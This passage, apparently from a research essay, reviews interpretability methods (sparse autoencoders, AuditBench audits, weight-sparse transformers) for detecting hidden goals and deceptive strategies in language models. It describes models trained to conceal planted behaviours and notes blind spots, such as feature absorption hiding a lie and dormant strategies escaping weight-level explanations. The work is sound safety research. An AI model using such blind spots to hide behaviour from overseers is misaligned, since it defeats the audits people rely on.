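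One reason may be how the agent used them. The tool showed the agent the 50 most active features at each token for 50 general prompts, after removing tokens whose features seemed unrelated to one another. If a model's loyalty to a country appears only in political conversations, general prompts may never activate the relevant features. The tool also did not compare the model with its state before training, which is how Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000. Sheshadri and colleagues add that agents sometimes neglect a useful tool, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to turn good evidence into a hypothesis.

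AuditBench is evidence against one way of using sparse autoencoders, but features for the hidden behaviours may still have been present. AuditBench also does not measure how often a method raises false alarms, because a session can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses.

Some of these models may also lack a deceptive strategy in the full sense, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the concealment in directly and it may not serve any goal the model has.

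### Features that look meaningful

Finding a feature with a sensible label is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

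To score a feature, a language model read text that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger networks, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

A random network has not been trained, so these features cannot reflect anything it learned about language. Heap and colleagues suggest that they may come from the text. Text is sparse because most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve or even amplify this sparsity. A feature that responds to the word "audit" could therefore appear in a network that has no concept of an audit.

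But features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess transformers in which sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

They conclude that high scores are not enough evidence and that researchers should compare them with scores for random networks. The toxic persona feature has better support, because adjusting it changed GPT-4o's behavior.

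A genuine feature may also be incomplete. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known faults of learned codes. The reconstruction leaves an uninterpretable error. One concept may split across several features. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For instance, a "deception" feature might not activate when the model falsely reports a test result, because a separate feature for false test reports activates instead. An inspector who monitored only the general feature would miss the lie.

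Korznikov and colleagues could measure such failures directly because they knew the units of their network. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to the output of one layer and gave it the right number of features and the right number of active ones. It rebuilt the output with a normalised squared error of only 0.038. But when they matched each true neuron's direction to the nearest feature, the average cosine similarity was 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. Matching the neurons to 8,192 random directions in the same 256-dimensional space instead would give about 0.24.

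Here the output was a sum of eight directions, the form a sparse autoencoder assumes. The autoencoder still described the layer largely in the wrong terms, even though it reproduced nearly all of what the layer did. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached a similarity of 0.709.

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find may do better without a sparse code. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries. In 2025, for example, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse autoencoder features did.

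The best reply is that probes and sparse autoencoders serve different purposes. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept, which are hard to collect for a deception that nobody has yet caught. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate concepts that nobody thought to label. Wang and colleagues say that it gave them hypotheses they could test immediately and that they made faster progress than with simpler methods. Their experience supports using sparse codes to generate hypotheses, then checking them with interventions or probes. The AuditBench results suggest that even generating hypotheses is difficult without a good comparison.

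### What built-in sparsity gains

If the network itself uses a sparse code, inspectors do not have to fit one afterwards and risk a mismatch. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* tests this idea by training CRATE language models with 1 to 12 layers on next-word prediction, alongside GPT-2 models with the same number of layers. The largest CRATE model has 81 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the largest GPT-2 model.

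For each neuron, a language model wrote an explanation from sample activations. A second model used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each word, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The study ran this test on random passages, on a mix of random passages and those that activated the neuron most, and, in a version developed at Anthropic, on much shorter passages.

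| Layers | Random passages: CRATE | Random passages: GPT-2 | Mixed passages: CRATE | Mixed passages: GPT-2 | Short passages: CRATE | Short passages: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.95 | 1.95 | 8.05 | 4.2 | 11.35 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 1.37 | 9.1 | 3.57 | 11.23 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6.36 | 3.14 | 7.96 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 8.52 |
| 12 | 5.12 | 2.67 | 6.8 | 6.34 | 8.88 | 8.65 |

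The study reports a relative improvement of up to 103 per cent, with six layers on random passages. The relative gains on that test are even larger with two and three layers, but mainly because GPT-2's scores there are so low. With one layer, GPT-2 does better on all three tests. With 12 layers, CRATE's advantage ranges from 3 to 92 per cent across the tests.

All the scores are low in absolute terms. If they are correlations multiplied by 100, as their size suggests, CRATE's 6.36 is a correlation of about 0.06. An explanation with that score accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity.

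The study also fitted sparse autoencoders to both types of model. On short passages, this raised the score by 34.8 points for CRATE and 38.1 for GPT-2. CRATE's built-in sparsity therefore provided only a small part of the gain that a fitted code could provide on that test. On mixed passages, the fitted code raised GPT-2's score by 6.5 points but lowered CRATE's by 10.2, probably because it left features inactive on almost every word.

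The stricter TopK rule gave a clearer result. Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer networks on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini then described what activated each of 100 random neurons per network and used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate that neuron.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Active neurons per token | Correctly sorted passages |
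|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, with the same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Dense, with about the same training performance | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The dense network of the same width does only slightly better than the narrow one, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. The price in prediction was small. From the 35 networks they trained, Korznikov and colleagues derived a formula for the loss:

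loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting the number of neurons that may be active in a layer from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. In these small networks, then, even a severe limit on active neurons puts little pressure on the network to give up useful content.

Korznikov and colleagues give an example that is directly relevant to goals. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left on in the perceptrons, it kept 95 per cent of that probability. Some of these neurons represented the character's hunger. When they forced a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

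The network thus represents something close to another agent's goal, Jack's wish for food, and uses it to predict what Jack will do. The network does not pursue food. The limit of eight active neurons did not prevent this representation and probably made it easier to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the 8,192-neuron sparse layers, to test the effect of using fewer neurons for the same computation. The imitation was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, but each dense neuron mixed the roles of roughly 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to four unrelated patterns, including words for body parts and expressions of time.

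Squeezing a computation into fewer neurons can preserve most of what it does while making it much harder to interpret. Someone who hopes to find a network's goals through compression should want many units with few active at once, because goals can be hard to see in a small number of units that are often active.

### Reading a fixed rule from the weights

Sparse activations help an inspector most with content that changes from one input to the next. They help less with a goal that is fixed in the weights, like the heater's 20 degrees. Sparse weights might expose such a goal, because they leave the inspector far fewer connections to follow.

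Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of Python code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its loss on that task at or below 0.15, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining connections formed the circuit for the task. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same general prediction loss.

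One task is to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Because a long list dilutes this average, Gao and colleagues predicted that it would cause the model to close nested lists wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. If inspectors could trace a rule for lying in the same way, they might predict a lie in a situation they had never tested.

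But the circuits for such behaviour would probably be much larger. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied in detail. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

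Ordinary networks may also be less tangled than this comparison suggests. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Using a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, they found that about 200 of the model's ordinary perceptron neurons were enough to reproduce its choices almost perfectly. These circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, but the result shows that a large model can have compact circuits without being trained for sparsity.

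Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one can explain a single weight without choosing a task first. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where this most changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions describing those places. To test a function f, they turned the weight back on only where f holds, and then only where it does not:

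recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not f − L₀) / (L_off − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, and L_off is its loss without the weight. L_f is the loss with the weight on only where f holds, and L_not f is the loss with it on only where f does not hold. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If turning it on only where f holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If turning it on only where f does not hold leaves an increase of 0.00085, the inverse is 0.15. These values give a score of 0.85.

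A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and held at no more than half of the positions in the text. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted a weight as robustly explained only if it passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights explained on the original text (per cent) | Robustly explained on new text (per cent) |
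|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse weights keep their advantage under the stricter test, which rules out most of the apparent explanations for dense models. But at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no robust explanation. The successful explanations describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Nearly all refer to one word or its immediate neighbours, and none involves tracking a situation across a whole prompt. A weight that matters only when the overseer cannot check the logs would probably count as unexplained, because a short function of nearby words cannot describe that condition.

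The method would also miss a dormant strategy. If a weight takes effect only after a cue that never appears in the test text, removing the weight doesn't change any predictions on that text, so the language model has nothing to describe.

Weight sparsity might still put more pressure on such a strategy than weight decay does. Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights, so a weight that serves only an unused strategy could drop straight to zero once useful weights outgrow it. But as with weight decay, weights that the strategy shares with useful abilities would survive.

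None of these four studies of networks with built-in sparsity planted a hidden goal or a deceptive strategy to see whether inspectors could find it. Gao and colleagues propose a step toward such a test. They trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between their activations, so that changing a concept in the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one. They suggest doing this for a narrow range of texts involving deception or goal-seeking, but have so far tried it only on two simple coding tasks.

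Researchers could test this directly by planting the same AuditBench behaviour in a sparse network and a dense one with equal prediction loss, then comparing how often auditors find it. Auditing copies without the behaviour would measure the false-alarm rate. The main obstacle is model size, because a five-layer model trained on children's stories is probably too weak to have a secret political loyalty. At current efficiency, a sparse model as capable as Llama 3.3 70B would take at least 100 times as much computation to train as a dense one.
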